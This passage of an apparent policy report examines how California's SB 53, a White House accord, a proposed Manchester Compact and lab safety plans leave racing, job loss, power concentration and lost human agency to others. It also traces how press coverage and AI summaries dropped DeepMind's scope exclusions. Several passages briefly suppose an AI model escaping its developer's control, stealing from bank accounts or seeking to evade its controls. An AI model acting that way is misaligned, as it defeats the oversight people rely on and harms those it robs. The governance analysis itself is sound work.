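- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
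- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A harm therefore has to meet the law's tests of size, form and cause, and mass unemployment can fail all three. If a million people each lose $60,000 in wages, the total is sixty times the law's financial threshold, but lost wages are not property damage. The losses also happen across thousands of workplaces over several years, and the model has only done what employers paid for.

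A slow harm, even one that kills people, could qualify only if a court was willing to treat all of it as one incident. Suppose an AI companion encourages users to withdraw from their families, and sixty of them die by suicide over two years. That is more than 50 deaths, but in sixty incidents. A court might find a single incident if a model escaped its developer's control and spent a year stealing small sums from millions of bank accounts, because there is one escape and one thief. No comparable event or actor connects the decisions of a society that gradually stops governing itself.

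SB 53's test of cause also excludes some sudden disasters. If more than 50 patients died because of the lost hospital records in the testing example, the death toll would be high enough, but the law's list of causes does not include ordinary malfunctions. If the same model had broken out of its developer's control and attacked the hospitals, the law would apply. SB 53 can thus cover the last step of a disaster that competition helped to cause. A developer must take that step into account in its framework but does not have to mention the competition.

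SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which limits how well the law covers concentration of power. If an administration used a frontier model to watch its critics, that would not count as a catastrophic risk as long as the surveillance was legal, and a government that is concentrating power may be able to change what is legal.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. *Trust but Verify* describes the New York law and Illinois's SB 315 as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired. Whether the threshold is 50 or 100 victims could matter after an explosion or an epidemic, but neither threshold would cover lost wages or a race between developers.

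The narrow definition lets a company tell what it has to assess and a court tell whether it has done so, which would be difficult if the law required every developer to manage "harm to society". *Trust but Verify* also argues that SB 53 should not be final. Because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, the law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. But that evidence will mostly concern the risks that the law defines, so after five years of these reports California should know much more about models that evade control than about how models change employment.

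### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as having four layers. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement.

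Each of the four layers operates within a single company. The three companies in the testing example could adopt all four and still test for only two weeks. Their internal teams and auditors would confirm that the tests had run as planned, and their boards would receive accurate reports. An auditor might object that two weeks was too short, but any company that lengthened its tests on its own would lose customers.

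The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This promise could do more to reduce racing, because they could use the meetings to agree on a minimum testing period. But Mascellino describes no requirement that they agree on one, and no limit on how fast they develop or release models.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". By mid-October, the White House and some of the leading companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint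 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, and noted that it too is voluntary.

Developers who leave the race for the American government to deal with are leaving it to a participant. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls itself "America's roadmap to win the race", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The race in the plan is between countries, so a government that wants to beat China could in principle still make its own companies test for three months. But every American model would then be released later, which is the consequence the government has been least willing to accept.

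### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee the conclusion of a letter from the country's AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also warned in the letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

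Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
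- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

If capabilities are advancing faster than oversight, governments can speed up oversight or slow down capabilities. The guardrails explicitly aim only to speed up oversight. They do not limit the rate of progress or mention competition between developers or countries. Read strictly, the guardrail on stepping in could still slow progress. If nobody could tell when a new model was going wrong, its developer would fail to meet the guardrail and would have to wait until somebody could. The published summary does not say whether Burnham intends this.

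The same guardrail almost covers the gradual loss of human agency, because it is meant to keep people able to intervene when AI goes wrong. But it doesn't cover the man who let his assistant run his life, since he could have intervened at any time and the assistant's advice was never wrong.

The compact is still a proposal. Even if the G20 adopted it, it would not legally bind member countries, and the group works by consensus, so one large member can prevent an agreement. In February, the United States used an AI summit in India to promote what the White House called "the rejection of global governance" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before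 the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could influence developers sooner than the compact, because a company can adopt a good test without waiting for a treaty.

### Problems, instruments and gaps

The table matches each problem with the instruments that come closest to it.

| Problem | Closest instrument | What it offers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing between developers | White House accord | Regular meetings at which companies could agree on common standards | Voluntary, with no limit on pace and no penalty for a company that ignores the standards |
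| Loss of work and income | EU Code, duty to identify other risks | A company could list job losses as a risk to economic security | The company decides whether to list them, and cannot replace the lost income |
| Concentration of power | EU Code, duty to identify other risks | The appendix gives it as an example | A company would have to report on its own power or that of its customers; California exempts lawful federal activity |
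| Gradual loss of human agency | EU Code, duty to identify other risks; Manchester Compact | Attention to fundamental rights, and to people's ability to step in | Both are about faulty or harmful AI, while people may give up decisions to AI that works well |

### Whether general law already does the job

These problems arguably don't need AI-specific laws, just as parliaments did not write a separate law of fraud for the telephone. The EU Code notes that other European laws complement it, and a country with unemployment benefits, competition authorities and free elections has institutions for at least three of the four problems.

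The reply is most convincing on lost income, because a state can compensate people without knowing which technology eliminated their jobs. Existing rules would still not cover many of the people affected. American law makes most employers with 100 or more workers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but this doesn't apply when a firm just stops hiring trainees. Unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have lost a job. The fall in the share of junior posts in Anthropic's technical hiring would therefore trigger neither the notice requirement nor unemployment payments.

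Tax law has a different weakness, in that revenue can fall when AI replaces workers. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. A firm replaces a clerk who earned $60,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000, and its profit rises by $50,000. The state used to collect $18,000 from the clerk's wages. It now collects $10,000 from the firm and at most $2,000 from the AI provider, just when the clerk needs support. Legislators could close the gap by raising the tax on profits, although companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can relocate. Legislators therefore have the power to act but have not decided to use it. OpenAI's proposal for automatic support when unemployment crosses a threshold would fit into this system without any new kind of institution.

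General law also forbids the crudest ways of concentrating power. Coups, bribery and ballot stuffing are crimes with or without AI. Competition authorities can act against a company that abuses a dominant position, but usually not against one that became dominant by selling a better product. Election law can protect the vote count, but it does not address Amodei's worry that citizens lose their leverage when the economy no longer needs their work. Laws against seizing power also depend on police officers, judges and officials willing to enforce them, and a government might have replaced those people with obedient AI.

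European law gives human agency some protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by a computer alone that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee issue the final decision. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. These rules protect people against particular decisions and manipulation, but they do not require a bank to keep anyone who could assess a loan without the computer, and they do not apply to people who freely follow an AI's good advice.

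Laws and agreements do least about racing between developers, and competition law can get in the way. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The three companies could probably agree lawfully on a shared method of testing, but an agreement to hold back their models for three months would look more like competitors restricting supply. Arguing that competition makes their products dangerous may not help them. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

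A legislature can make that argument even though competitors can't. If Congress required every developer to test for three months, the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement. Amodei proposed a rule of this kind in November, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but no government has enacted one.

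## What the announcement, the press and automatic summaries kept of DeepMind's exclusions

Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety, a 145-page technical paper published on 2 April 2025, excludes mistakes and structural risks from its scope. Neither the company's announcement nor six articles about the paper, including one by a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned this. A government can take up a problem that a developer has left to others only if somebody there knows about the omission. Few officials will read the paper itself, and they are more likely to see the announcement, a news article or a chatbot's summary.

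### From "out of scope" to "a deeper focus"

The exclusion was first weakened in the paper's own ordinary abstract. Shah and colleagues state it in an extended abstract several pages long, with a reason for each of the two excluded areas. In the one-paragraph ordinary abstract, they name all four areas and write only that they "focus" on two. Four of the paper's authors then wrote the announcement, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, so its wording can't be attributed to a press officer who misunderstood the research. A day later, Google (2025) posted a short notice about the paper on its main company blog.

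| Text | Wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Extended abstract | "these risks are out of scope of this paper" | The paper has no plan for structural risks |
| Abstract | "we focus on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment" | Two areas get most of the attention, or all of it |
| Announcement | "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment" | All four areas get attention, and two get more |
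| Google's notice | Nothing about risk areas | Google DeepMind has a paper on developing AGI responsibly |

"Focus" leaves open whether the other two areas get a little attention or none, but "deeper" suggests that they get some. Suppose a city announces that its flood plan explores rivers, the sea, blocked drains and a failing dam, with a deeper focus on rivers and the sea. People who live below the dam would expect at least a few pages on dam failure. If the city had told them that dam failure was out of scope, they would have asked who was dealing with it.

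The paper does "explore" all four areas in a sense, as the announcement says, because it defines them, gives examples of each and lists four measures against mistakes. But Dragan and colleagues also call the approach "systematic and comprehensive", which is hard to reconcile with having no plan for structural risks.

DeepMind's announcement lists the four risk areas, then devotes sections to misuse and misalignment without naming accidents or structural risks again. Two later passages come close to mentioning the excluded risks. In the section on misuse, DeepMind warns that AI may influence public beliefs "in ways that could lead to unintended societal consequences". Misuse is deliberate by definition, so an unintended consequence for society would often be a structural risk instead. Near the end, DeepMind calls a coordinated international approach to governance "critical". A reader who knew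 about the exclusion would recognise this as part of handing those risks over to governments, but to other readers it looks like a general wish for cooperation.

The announcement also uses the word "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes". In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's older usage, accidents include most misalignment, so a reader who knows that usage could think the plan against misalignment already covers accidents.

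The announcement by Dragan and colleagues does not state the exclusion, though it mentions a famous move in a game of Go, a free course on AGI safety and two internal councils. Announcements have to be short, but one sentence would have been enough, such as: "We do not plan here for accidents, which ordinary engineering should keep from becoming severe, or for structural risks, which often need new institutions."

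### How six articles described the plan

An article about the paper can include up to four facts about the plan's scope: that there are four areas of risk, that the plan focuses on two, that the other two are out of scope, and why.

Two of the six articles come from general or business news outlets: Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* and Nolan's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* in Fortune. Three come from the technology press: SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025), The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*, and ActuIA's *DeepMind invites AI community to collaborate for safe and responsible AI development*, an undated translation from French. The sixth is *Import AI 407*, an issue of the AI research newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark.

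| Article | Four areas | Focus on two | Other two out of scope | Paper's reason | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | No | No | No | "offers ways to reduce the risks" |
| Nolan | Yes | No | No | No | "focused on misuse prevention" |
| SiliconANGLE | Yes | No | No | No | "a comprehensive framework" |
| The Decoder | Yes | Yes | No | No | "The current focus is on the first two" |
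| ActuIA | Yes | Yes | No | No | "They primarily focus on managing the risks of misuse and misalignment" |
| Clark | Yes | No | No | No | "a detailed set of interventions" |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

All six writers listed the four risk areas, and two added that DeepMind's plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. None wrote that the other two areas were out of scope. DeepMind's announcement also listed the four areas and stated the focus, but it didn't say the other two were out of scope.

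Even The Decoder and ActuIA changed the meaning. The word "current" in The Decoder's picture caption suggests that Google DeepMind will turn to the other areas later, which the paper does not promise. ActuIA explained the focus by calling misuse and misalignment "the most direct and urgent threats", which is not the paper's reason. ActuIA's readers could conclude that structural risks can wait, whereas the paper's point that a developer can do much less about them implies that somebody else has to act.

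Some of the other articles suggest that the plan covers all four risks. SiliconANGLE gave economic disruption and power imbalances as examples of structural risks, and wrote in a later paragraph that DeepMind was working on oversight, training techniques and tools for estimating uncertainty "to mitigate these threats". A reader could easily infer that better training methods will prevent economic disruption. Clark wrote that Google DeepMind was intervening to deal with all four risks, but gave examples only for misuse and misalignment.

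Nolan described the strategy as focused on preventing misuse, which made it look narrower than it is, since the paper also sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. She quoted the passage that leaves the severity threshold to society but did not mention the excluded areas.

Axios wrote that Google offers ways to reduce the risks in each category, including "societal shifts and policy changes". This overstates what the paper offers on structural risks. But Axios also interviewed Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, who said that regulation had to be part of society's response and that AGI "can and should be regulated". Axios's readers could tell from this that the company did not consider its own measures sufficient, though they did not learn which problems those measures leave out.

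The six articles are a small sample, chosen for their availability, and don't include the coverage in TechCrunch and Ars Technica. Even in a random sample, a count of zero out of six would prove little about the press as a whole. If 39 per cent of all articles had mentioned the exclusion, six random ones would still all miss it about once in twenty times (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The scoring also involves judgement. A lenient reader might give Nolan credit for mentioning a focus at all, which would raise that count from two to three. The two counts of zero are more secure, since none of the six articles comes close to stating that an area was out of scope.

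### Where the exclusion got lost

The announcement can't fully explain how the press covered the exclusions. It uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes", so a writer's choice of word is a clue to which text they used. SiliconANGLE and Clark wrote "accidents". So did The Decoder, although it also reported the paper's estimates of how much computing power developers could have by 2030. Axios and Nolan wrote "mistakes", and ActuIA's translator chose "errors".

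At least three of the writers therefore seem to have used the paper itself, yet they left out the exclusion, which is in its opening pages. Writers can swap one word for another, so wording is weak evidence of which source any one of them used. One article in each group mentioned the focus on two areas. The omissions still suggest that a better announcement alone would not have solved the problem.

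The articles preserved another of the paper's caveats much better. Shah and colleagues were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI would arrive but found it "plausible" that developers would build it by 2030. Five of the articles report this date. Axios, Nolan, The Decoder and Clark described it in their text as only a possibility. ActuIA turned it into an estimate that AGI "should be achieved by the end of this decade", and the headline on Nolan's article uses the word "predicts", although her text does not.

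Journalists can therefore pass on a caveat from this paper. The most likely reason they kept "plausible" and dropped the exclusion is where each appears. "Plausible" is part of the claim about 2030, so a writer who copies the claim usually copies the caveat too. The exclusion comes several paragraphs after the definitions of the four areas, so a writer can copy the list accurately without it. The date also makes a better headline, which gives editors a reason to check it. If placement is the reason, a developer could keep an exclusion from being dropped by putting it in the same sentence as the list, such as "We identify four areas of risk and plan for only two of them."

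### What happens to caveats in health news

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues investigated whether exaggeration in health news came from journalists or universities. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and 668 related news stories.

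One kind of exaggeration they looked for was claiming cause and effect where the paper reported only a correlation. For example, a paper might find that people who eat more walnuts sleep better, and the press release might say that walnuts improve sleep. About a third of the relevant press releases overstated causes like this. When the press release did so, 81 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it did not. Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press releases.

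The team later studied caveats in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), adding press releases from scientific journals for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. The odds that a news story contained a caveat about a causal claim were about 9.5 times as high when the press release contained one. Journalists were no less likely to cover research when the press release had caveats.

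Suppose that one article in twenty would have mentioned Google DeepMind's exclusion without prompting. The odds of a mention would then be 1 to 19, meaning one article that mentions it for every 19 that don't. If a sentence in the announcement had the same effect as a caveat in a health press release, the odds would rise 9.5-fold, to 1 to 2, and about one article in three would mention the exclusion. That would be a large improvement, but most readers would still not hear of it.

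*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first study with British university research from 2014 and 2015 and again found that exaggeration in the news was associated with exaggeration in press releases. The first study may have led press offices to exaggerate less. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 28 per cent of press releases about correlational research overstated causation in 2014, before the first study had received wide publicity, and 13 per cent did in 2015. However, the uncertainty ranges (16 to 45 per cent and 6 to 25 per cent) overlap, and the fall in exaggerated news stories was not statistically significant.

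All of these studies are observational, so they can't establish that a caveat in the press release led reporters to include it. A scientist who insists on a caveat in the press release may also insist on it when a reporter calls. Caveats in health research also usually limit what the evidence proves, while Google DeepMind's exclusion limits what the company plans to do. And many health reporters rely almost entirely on the press release, whereas Nolan evidently read at least part of the paper, so an extra sentence in the announcement would probably have changed SiliconANGLE's coverage more than hers.

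Of the health studies' findings, the one about coverage may apply most easily to AI companies. A company might leave out an exclusion for fear that a modest announcement will attract less interest, but the studies don't support that fear. Google DeepMind had even less reason for it, because it is a major AI company and was writing about technology that could "permanently destroy humanity", a phrase that Fortune put in its headline.

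### Summaries written by AI

More and more readers will learn what such a paper says from a language model. An early example is *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report*, on AiNews.com. Alicia Shapiro, who wrote it, disclosed that ChatGPT had helped with the writing, research and ideas, and that the final editorial choices were Shapiro's own.

Shapiro's article scores zero on the scale used for the six articles. It describes a "three-pronged framework" of capability control, motivation control and societal resilience instead of listing the four areas of risk. The first two prongs loosely match the paper's measures against misuse and misalignment. The third includes global policy cooperation and institutions that can contain and recover from AI incidents. The closest match to it in the paper's plan is the use of AI to strengthen society's defences against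 misuse. Shapiro's readers would think that Google DeepMind had a programme for society's institutions, which is roughly what the company had put out of scope.

One article can't show how language models usually treat exclusions, and it is impossible to tell whether Shapiro or ChatGPT came up with the three prongs. Journalists at Axios and SiliconANGLE also implied that the plan was broader than it is, and there is no sign that they used a model.

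Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, offer much better evidence on models in general. They had ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, summarise scientific texts, and compared 4,900 of the summaries with the originals to find conclusions broader than the research supported. For example, if a study found that a drug relieved headaches in sixty Danish nurses, a summary overgeneralises if it states that the drug relieves headaches.

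Most of the models did this even when explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 10 summaries out of 100, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean about 35 out of 100 for the models, or three and a half times as many.

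These models are nearly two years old, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The problem may remain, because the newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones. It would be easy to test current models.

Dropping "in sixty Danish nurses" from a summary is similar to dropping "out of scope", since both omissions remove a limit on what the original covers. But the study did not include corporate safety plans, and a model might handle an explicit exclusion better than a limit that the reader has to infer from the sample size. Readers can also ask a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, which risks the paper leaves out, and a good model with the full paper should be able to answer. Still, a reader who has just seen a confident summary of a "comprehensive" plan has little reason to ask.

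### What readers end up believing

The health studies and Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment compare one text with another. They don't measure what readers believed afterward, which can differ from what the text says. Someone who reads Legg's call for regulation in Axios may correctly guess that Google DeepMind has no plan of its own for dictatorships made more stable by AI. Someone else may read the words "out of scope" in the paper and forget them by the following week, but still remember the diagram of four equal boxes.

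An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to read the paper's extended abstract, the announcement, one of the articles, or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Does Google DeepMind have a plan for the case where a society hands so many decisions to AI that it can no longer take them back? If not, who is supposed to deal with it? Would AI be safe if everything in the company's plan worked? The group that reads nothing is necessary because many people may already assume that an AI company plans for every danger it can identify.

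Such a study wouldn't have to be large. Suppose each group had 200 people, and 50 per cent of those who read the announcement believed the plan covered structural risks, against 30 per cent of those who read the extended abstract. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 9 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The result would also show what needs to change. If readers of the extended abstract were much better informed, companies could correct most of the misunderstanding by including the exclusion in their announcements. If both groups were equally wrong, the phrase "out of scope" would itself be unclear, perhaps because people outside research take it to mean that a problem is unimportant. Authors would then have to write more plainly that they have no plan for the problem and that someone else needs one.

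## What specialist readers noticed, and what they concluded

None of the six articles about Google DeepMind's paper mentioned what the paper excludes. Specialists who wrote about the safety strategy documents did better, because they usually worked from the documents themselves. Several noticed that a risk, a date or another company was missing, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Most of the specialists wrote on blogs and forums whose readers already worry about AI, so their reactions cannot show how often experts in general notice an exclusion.

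### An exclusion that Mowshowitz accepted

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the paper's scope and argued that Google is in no position to solve some problems, "only to identify" them, because governance is not up to a company. He thought it virtuous to lay out the whole problem and then describe what the company is doing about part of it.

He accepted the exclusion of structural risks, though he did not think them small. He expects that in a world of many superintelligent agents, people would soon stop making the decisions and would eventually have no place at all, even if every agent did what its user asked. If Google solved both misuse and misalignment, humanity would, in his view, be in a much better position but "still be on track to lose".

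He had some doubts about the paper's reasoning on mistakes. When there is no adversary, developers can use their own intelligence and the AI's to find and fix errors. But he expected mistakes to keep growing in importance for a long time, and wanted somebody to plan for them. He still considered it "totally fine" for this paper to leave them out.

Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the paper's postponement of slower work, such as mathematical theories of how agents behave. Shah and colleagues concentrate on techniques that developers can use soon, though they describe the slower work as also worth funding. Mowshowitz thought it would be a major mistake if everyone gave up on such research. He would have liked universities to do it, but considered them too slow and too short of resources, and thought that charities could fund only so much. He thought Google was "a great spot" for it.

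His verdicts therefore seem to depend on who else could do the work. Google may leave rules to governments because it can't make them itself, but it should do more long-range research because nobody else is likely to do enough. By the same reasoning, he could have objected to the paper's exclusion of races between developers, since Google is one of the few organisations that can slow its own part of the race. He noted only that the paper mentions the problem in its call for governance.

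Other critics have praised companies for publishing plans they disagreed with. Rob Bensinger wrote on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who disagreed with OpenAI's approach to alignment research but strongly supported its decision to publish it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too, which would give critics something definite to correct.

Mowshowitz objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI announced the change and gave reasons. OpenAI could have kept testing its models for persuasion without any new law or institution.

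### Matuschak's objections to Anthropic's essay

Andy Matuschak is an independent researcher who designs software for learning. In his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, last updated in April 2023, he found the essay "awfully unpersuasive on AI risk" and had three complaints about what it left out.

He found no discussion of anyone's incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up. For example, an employee whose shares will double in value after a successful release has a reason to accept a doubtful test result. If the company claimed it would resist this pressure, he thought it needed to explain how.

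He also found no account of how Anthropic would deal with governments or affect other laboratories, including whether they would pay attention to any safety research it published, and why.

Finally, he thought the two sources of risk Anthropic named, alignment failures and disruption, left out "bad people doing bad things", which at the time worried him much more than technical alignment failures did.

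The last complaint is accurate about the two sources but slightly unfair to the essay, which mentions deliberate misuse among the problems that would remain if alignment proved easy. Anthropic also wrote that it hoped to spread safer training methods to other laboratories, and to "sound the alarm" if no method worked. But it did not explain why a competitor would adopt a method that cost money, or stop because Anthropic was alarmed.

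Anthropic later changed its position on two of these points. Amodei's 2026 essay gives misuse two categories of its own, and the scaling policy of the same year starts from the problem of what competitors will do. Matuschak, an outsider, had identified both gaps in 2023, within a month of the original essay's publication and without the three years of experience Anthropic has gained since. There is no evidence that his note influenced either document.

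Matuschak had "zero faith" in the essay's one research programme on society because he believed that Anthropic lacked connections to the professions it would need, though he allowed that he might not know the right people there. He also doubted that interpretability research would help in time, particularly with disruption. His objection was thus partly to the essay's scope and partly to Anthropic's competence, and a section on labour markets would have addressed only the first.

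### Alexander and Soares on OpenAI's first statement

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to the delay in OpenAI's plan. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted "in the future, when climate change starts to be a real threat". Readers might welcome the promise but wonder whether anyone would recognise that moment, whether it had already passed, and whether an oil company would ever admit that it had come.

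He then compared OpenAI's case for gradual release with its schedule. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought society had not even partially adapted to any of them.

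Alexander also tried to make the best case for waiting. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can slow down now, when researchers can study only how to stop chatbots from using offensive language, or later, when they can study models that might invent weapons. Two extra years would be more useful later, so the careful developers should keep their lead until then. Alexander doubted they could. Several companies had matched OpenAI's language models within months, which suggested that fast research moved everyone forward together. The plan also required companies to give up profitable releases just when their models became most valuable.

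Later events partly support each side. Amodei gave a similar reason in 2026 for not having backed a pause in 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work that autumn, so some of the promised caution did happen. But leading American developers are now rarely more than a few months apart, so neither company had a two-year lead to give up.

Alexander considered the possibility that OpenAI was insincere, but decided to "take the W", meaning accept the statement as a win and hold the company to it. He wanted firmer triggers for the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI, and asked who would decide that the rival was close or careful enough. He set a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

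In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published many passages from a draft Altman had sent him, alongside the final versions. The draft named only two dangers, "misuse and drastic accidents", and then said that "we have to figure out how to get it right". The final version added "societal disruption" to the dangers and, in the next sentence, replaced "we" with "society and the developers of AGI". OpenAI thus added the danger it could do least about and gave society part of the responsibility for getting AGI right.

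Soares read the draft line by line and did not ask for the third danger. He marked the draft sentence "+1", though its list had no social or structural category, and his later reservation was that accidents were a much greater risk than misuse. The statement thanks ten people by name for reviewing drafts, including Allan Dafoe, who had argued in 2019 that misuse and accidents were too few categories. The two versions do not show who suggested adding the third danger.

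The draft promised to "significantly change our plans" if the downsides of releasing models grew too large. Soares also told Altman that this promise was too vague to understand. The final version added only the words "around continuous deployment", which narrowed the promise without making it clearer.

### How two authors explain the paper's limits

Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper, told Filan that the paper's four areas are mainly useful for organising countermeasures. He gave AI suffering as an example of a risk the paper leaves out. He also pointed to gaps within misuse and misalignment, the two of those areas it covers.

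One gap concerns requests from one AI system to another. Filan noted that most work on misuse is about a person who wants a weapon, whereas a misaligned AI might want to know how to evade its controls. Albanie said the paper defers this question, though it is becoming more important. The paper also does not explicitly address harm that builds up in small pieces across many actors, who may use models from different developers. For example, one company's agent might list the employees of a waterworks, another's might write them a polite email, and a third's might build a login page. Each step could look innocent to the company monitoring it, but together the steps make an attack.

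Albanie also said that development would have to stop if AI progress became too fast for researchers to complete their safety checks. He presented a halt as a consequence of failed checks, not as a founding rule of the plan. But the closer the race, the more reason a company has to call a weak check good enough. The plan therefore relies on Google DeepMind to resist competitive pressure, a risk that the paper excludes.

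Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, attributed its limits to how far ahead his team plans. In an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recorded in December 2025, Robert Wiblin asked him what the plan would not prioritise. Without mentioning structural risks, Shah said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every problem that superintelligence might cause, because nobody can list those problems yet. If the team found itself unprepared for the coming period, he said, the company might slow down, pause or talk to governments.

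Shah still considers governance important. He agrees with the paper that AI is likely to speed up safety research along with the rest of AI research. But governance needs different skills, and officials may be unwilling to use AI for it, so it could become the bigger bottleneck. If he had to change careers, speeding up governance would be one of his top two choices.

Wiblin then asked which issues only national governments could address but might neglect because they were not using AI. Shah said he had no concrete examples in mind. He wanted somebody to watch AI companies and hold them accountable, and thought it would be "so shocking" if nothing else needed government action. It would be unfair to make much of an unprepared answer to a narrow question, especially since his paper lists several structural risks. But officials would need more than this to start work, because they could assign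 an agency to watch AI companies but not to react to whatever else comes up.

The person who posted the interview transcript on LessWrong, in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, disagreed with Shah mainly about how hard alignment is and about monitoring a model's written reasoning. The paper's plan covers both topics, so this reader's main objections were not about scope either.

### What comparisons and rankings leave out

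A comparison posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 was presented as covering every laboratory's safety plan, but it covered only the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its main table has rows for the dangerous abilities each company monitors and for the company's tests, safeguards and internal governance. The comparison did report that OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The table makes such differences between the frameworks easy to see, but it has no row for a problem that all three omit.

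The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including safety research, whistleblower protections and military work. The table shows whether each comparison covers the four problems that developers most clearly leave to others.

| Problem | Comparison of three frameworks | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
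| Racing between developers | No row, but the text warns that companies may drop their safeguards if the race heats up | No indicator, but the summary criticises companies for weakening their promises to pause |
| Loss of work and income | No row | No indicator |
| Concentration of power | No row | No indicator; the institute lists it among harms that its benchmarks miss |
| Gradual loss of human agency | No row | No indicator; the same list includes the "erosion of users' cognitive independence" |

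The institute explains part of this pattern. Because companies control what they disclose, it based its indicators on public evidence and focused "where meaningful differences between companies were identifiable". If none of the nine companies has a plan for unemployment, an indicator for such plans would not distinguish between them.

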